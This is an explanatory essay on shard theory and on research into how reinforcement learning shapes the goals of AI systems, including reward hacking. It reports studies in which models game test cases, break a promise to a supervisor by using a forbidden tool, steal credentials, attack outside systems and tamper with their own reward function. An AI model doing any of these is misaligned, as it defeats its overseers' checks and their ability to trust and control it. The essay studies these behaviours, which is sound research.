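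This matters for AI because somebody has to write the equivalent of those lines. Almost all research on reinforcement learning uses what Byrnes calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. He thinks human social instincts also involve rewards for what a person is thinking. By January 2026 he believed that behaviourist rewards would always give a brain-like AI badly misaligned goals, and that only rewards which take account of its thoughts might avoid this.

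He also thinks today's language models are profoundly different from brains, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating text. Pope, by contrast, considers language models the best evidence that AI already learns as people do.

### Deliberate thought

*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, a review published in June 2024, compared shard theory with the psychology of learning. The theory's account of context has experimental support. In one study, people searched for coloured circles, and some colours earned them money. Those colours later caught their attention faster, especially in people whose brains released more dopamine.

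But this kind of conditioning is only one of several ways people learn, and the review mainly criticizes shard theory for neglecting top-down influences. A dieter may reach for juice, remember the diet and take water instead. Then he may recall hearing that diets are bad for mental health, and change his mind again. Conscious thought connects experiences from unrelated situations, so a person's values may be less tied to particular contexts than shards are. People also learn most of the concepts behind their long-term plans through instruction and imitation.

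Filan offered himself as an example on AXRP. He is a vegan who turns down meat for moral reasons, although he doesn't dislike the taste. Pope thought this unusual and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry among their beliefs, which can extend their concern from humans to animals. More generally, he said that a shard's context can be a state of mind. For instance, noticing that one is thinking rudely might activate a shard that makes the next thought more polite. This allows the theory to include top-down influence but also makes it harder to refute, since almost any influence of one thought on another could then count as a shard.

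### Explaining what psychologists already knew

Turner and Pope had a similar difficulty with behavioural evidence. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few will give the same amount to save a child far away. Turner and Pope explained that people's past rewards for helping came mostly from helping face to face, so seeing a child in trouble activates the value of helping more strongly than just knowing about one.

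In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, about two thirds of participants went on giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Turner and Pope suggested that rewards for obeying parents and teachers had produced an obedience shard, which an authority figure in an official setting would activate.

Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that people have innate drives to help those they can see and to defer to those of higher status. As an example of something the theory excludes, Turner and Pope imagined people becoming timid around tall sunflowers. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because no innate reward involves tall sunflowers, and people don't behave that way. But hardly any theory of human values would predict it. Pope acknowledged on AXRP that most of the theory's successes were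 retrodictions, or explanations of facts already known.

Sunk costs are a harder test of the theory. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. By Turner's genome argument, genes can't detect that someone perceives a sunk cost, so the bias has to be learned, perhaps by applying a rule against waste too widely. Turner and Pope admitted that an experiment with pigeons seemed to contradict this explanation. The birds persisted with a task when they would have done better to give up and start again, and no one had taught them not to waste things. A pigeon might still learn persistence from simpler rewards, since persistence is often rewarded. That would save the theory, but it would then need a different explanation for each species.

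### From brains to networks

Even a correct account of how people form values would help with AI only if networks learn in a similar way. Pope's most direct evidence on AXRP came from studies that compared the inner activity of language models with recordings from the brain's language areas while model and brain processed the same text. A linear formula can predict much of the brain's activity from the model's. The predictions are far better with a trained model than with an untrained one, and in some studies they were about as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed. One study found a closer match when the model learned to predict several words ahead, as the brain presumably does.

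Pope also argued that the data a system learns from shape it more than its design does. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. By the end of training, correcting the network on a single point near the edge tended to change the radius of the whole circle rather than just the edge around that point. The network had learned from its data both the answer and a sensible way to revise it, and Pope expects brains to do the same.

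Filan replied that if data matter so much, people and language models should turn out quite different, since they learn from such different data. Pope pointed out that people born blind have much the same morals as everyone else, and that people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since infancy behave almost normally. He concluded that human values are robust to large changes in what a person learns from. But blind children still have parents and friends, and presumably the same innate rewards as other children. Their example shows that values survive the loss of a sense, which Byrnes's theory would also predict, but not that values would survive a change of rewards. The brain recordings have a similar limitation, because two systems can represent a sentence in the same way and have different values.

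Many alignment researchers compare AI training with evolution instead. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures that use contraception, which suggests that training might also produce goals its designers never intended. Pope (2023) rejected this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope observed that the animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps, but everything they learned is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of traits. AI training is much more like learning within a lifetime, because it changes the network's weights directly and each step builds on the last.

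The argument is good, but it also weakens Turner's use of evolution to show that agents needn't want what training selects for. A child also starts learning with rewards that evolution adjusted over a very long time, whereas AI developers have to choose rewards without that help.

### What networks lack

Critics of the human analogy first point out that hunger and pain give a child something to care about before it understands anything, and that a network has neither. A child also depends for years on people who feed and correct it. Adults have roughly equal power, so they usually need one another's cooperation. One critic doubted that a person who had always been able to destroy any opponent would grow up caring about others, and pointed to how people treat animals, which can't resist them.

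Defenders answered that nobody can tell which differences matter without knowing how the human mechanism works. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can. Some people care about animals, and developers would need to reproduce only what happens in those people. This is a good reason to study them but a poor reason for confidence, because many people care little about strangers. Byrnes noted that plenty of adults don't even try to look after their own children. Pope accepted on AXRP that some people are evil and that a theory which ruled this out would be wrong about humans.

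Pope didn't want to copy everything about people. A person can think about ethics in private and adopt a completely different moral philosophy without any outward sign, and Pope considered this a bad property in an AI. He preferred that GPT-4's weights change only when its developers train it on text they can inspect. This qualifies his case for reproducing the human process as closely as possible, since developers would first have to know which parts to leave out.

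Even if Miller's objections refuted shard theory as an account of people, the theory could still be true of networks. But Chan thought in December 2022 that refuting it for people would make the theory significantly less credible and would probably require a very different approach to the research.

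## What have experiments on trained networks shown?

When Turner set himself that deadline in December 2022, he wanted results he would not have reached without thinking of reward as a chisel. He wrote little more theory, and later explained that he had got stuck and burned out. Some readers told him they had known his ideas all along, although he didn't think they had understood them, and he felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. More theory also seemed less important while he hadn't confirmed his basic suspicion that real trained systems develop several goals that activate in different situations. He decided to look for evidence in networks instead.

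### Cheese in the corner

Turner's team tested this suspicion on a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Those researchers had used a policy gradient method on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, rewarding the network only for reaching the cheese, which they always put in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. As with the coin that is always on the right, this training could not distinguish an agent that wanted cheese from one that wanted the corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

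Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reaches a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the team controlled for path length. It should make no difference to an agent that considers only how far it has to walk, so this agent seems to be more attracted to cheese that is close by in the image.

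The team then looked inside the network, which about halfway through holds 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They found by eye 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced their contents with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's position.

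Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. In another experiment, the team recorded how the network's activity changed when they put cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing its moves. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese.

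This is the most direct test of shard theory in a network, and it came out as Turner had hoped. He has since described his team's work as strong evidence that trained policies learn a blend of goals that different situations activate, which overstates the result a little. Representing the cheese's location is not the same as wanting the cheese, and subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent. The behaviour would also fit a single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance.

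The team studied a finished network, too. Their results don't show how the two tendencies developed during training or how they combine into one decision, the questions on which shard theory most needed evidence. The study came out in October 2023, within Turner's year, but the researchers who trained the network already knew that it sometimes ignored the cheese.

### Honest answers, dishonest lessons

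Turner suggested to two researchers he was mentoring that a system might learn specification gaming even from training that never rewarded it. One of them, Ariana Azarbal, tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). Researchers usually blame specification gaming on training that rewarded it by mistake.

Azarbal gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong case specially. A standing instruction told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. She discarded those answers, removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating, and trained the model on 146 honest answers, many of which she had checked by hand.

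After training, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When trained on honest answers with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth pointed out that one was wrong. The model learned to reason about the tests without being told to, and on some new problems it acted on that reasoning. The same data also made the larger GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after training, but still more than when Azarbal left the instruction in.

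Turner called this a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He had withdrawn that idea in 2022 as a general claim about policy gradients, and a commenter on the post explained why the experiment doesn't re-establish it. Training on a piece of reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen whatever inside the network originally produced that reasoning, because the weights move towards the easiest way of producing the same words.

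Other commenters objected that researchers had worried long before 2022 about systems that do well in training for the wrong reasons. One credited Turner's framework with suggesting the experiment at all, which is often harder than predicting the result. That credit seems fair. The result supports the general advice to look at what training reinforces besides the final answer, but it has little to do with shards. Azarbal also thought the effect almost certainly did not explain why today's leading models cheat, and agreed that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable check.

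Developers have their own reasons to care why a model gives the right answer. For example, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was exploring training methods meant to teach its models why its principles matter.

### Changing the prompt

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that if removing a permissive instruction can teach a model to cheat, adding one during training might have the opposite effect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could also "solve" by tampering with the test. They added a sentence hinting at this loophole to each training prompt, and the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared.

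Azarbal has since worked on a related method called recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then reinforces them under a more tolerant prompt. This is the reverse of the prompt change that had made GPT-4o-mini cheat. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that inoculation works simply because changing the prompt changes what the model associates with the behaviour.

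The result with the Qwen models is consistent with shard theory but doesn't test it. A shard theorist could describe the models as having a value that one sentence activates, but any system that learns what to write after a given prompt might behave the same way.

The choice of prompt matters more if cheating spreads to other behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in November 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misaligned in situations unlike their training. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this but can still leave undesirable behaviour.

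Teaching the same lesson as a general belief seems to work less well. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers first trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented specification gaming as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not stop misalignment from spreading, which suggests that a model's stated understanding of its training may not control what it learns.

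### How much comes from imitation?

Shard theory traces values to reward, but a language model learns mostly by imitation. After pretraining, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce example answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both of these later stages to find out which one sets a model's values. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

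Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and quickly. When the team trained a small Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points. These shifts reflect the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted models to follow instructions, and probably gave little thought to immigration.

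Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the model's stance little, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With these, one common method shifted the model's stance considerably, though the shift was only partial when the model had rarely taken the preferred stance before. PPO, a policy gradient method, still had almost no effect, because it penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

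Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) extends this to a leading commercial model. To the team's surprise, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and little from reinforcement learning. The team warned against assuming the same of other models or later versions of Gemini.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind, reports that deleting examples of a bad trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy. The traits studied included confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. As in Azarbal's experiment, removing the bad outcomes did not reliably remove the tendency.

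These results fit Pope's view that human and machine learning are mostly prediction with a little reinforcement added. They fit less well with the idea that values grow out of past rewards. But a stance on immigration is a narrow kind of value, and Bhatia and colleagues did not test whether it affects how a model acts on somebody's behalf, which reinforcement learning might still shape.

### Turner's second thoughts about reward

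As language models began to cheat on tests more often, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He nearly agreed and drafted an admission that some of his predictions had failed, but then remembered that those predictions were not about cheating on tests.

Turner's explanation is that "reward hacking" can mean either specification gaming or reward optimization. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test is engaged in specification gaming, but that doesn't make it a reward optimizer. He thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, which his 2022 argument didn't rule out.

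Turner also cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is reasonable evidence that the models of the time had little tendency to tamper with their reward. The experiment does not show whether they chose ordinary actions to get reward, and Turner acknowledges that researchers don't know how to test this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean that it wants to do well, or may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It might also want reward as a means to something else.

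Turner has given up his argument that a system will care about other things before it learns what reward is. He now accepts that language models may begin reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He says he missed this because he didn't yet understand language models deeply and was used to picturing a robot with a reward button.

He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models learn about reward early. He also thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately train a language model to put reward first. And he worries that a model might absorb the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, come to see itself as a clever AI, and behave accordingly. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, offers some support for this worry. They trained models on documents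 that discussed Claude's tendency to game specifications but gave no examples, and this alone could make the models game specifications more or less often, though they called the work preliminary.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer on its own. He would count himself wrong if a credible published result showed a system that meets all of these conditions:

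- It chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- It came to do so through standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

His second prediction is about the cause. It would fail if such a result also appeared in a model that had never read about AI, if the result persisted after the removal of stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or if a credible analysis traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

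### Do current models want reward?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed part of the problem of inferring motives from behaviour. A model that aims to please its users will act like one that aims to please its grader, the process that scores its answers, as long as users and grader prefer the same thing. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about these preferences. They trained one copy on artificial documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference influences the model more. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models tend to recognise that as a test.

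They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence over code style grew during the run, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

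In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
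|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. Once the model had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up the task, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done.

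That resembles a preference for reward over the task, but it doesn't meet Turner's conditions. The documents may have made honesty more attractive in itself, and keeping a promise is not an attempt to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model seeking approval for its own sake and one seeking it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run. Even so, the result counts against the expectation that reward will leave a model caring mainly about what came before the reward.

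Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, came closer to producing what Turner doubted. At Anthropic, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew a model could game. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

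The model's willingness to tamper with its reward bears on Turner's last condition. The training used reinforcement learning, but the researchers deliberately picked environments with loopholes, so it is debatable whether the training was standard. Anthropic expects specification gaming to become harder to reduce as models advance, which would make such training less unusual. But a model that tampers with its reward may still not prefer reward to the task more than 70% of the time when it has to choose. In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how it was scored, but this does not meet Turner's criteria either.

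Qi and colleagues found that their model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and they saw no sign that it sought reward beyond its current task. According to shard theory, the model would have a desire for reward that only certain situations activate, and better values that govern its behavior in the rest. But a model that cared only about its score might behave the same way, since it would have no score to pursue without a grader.
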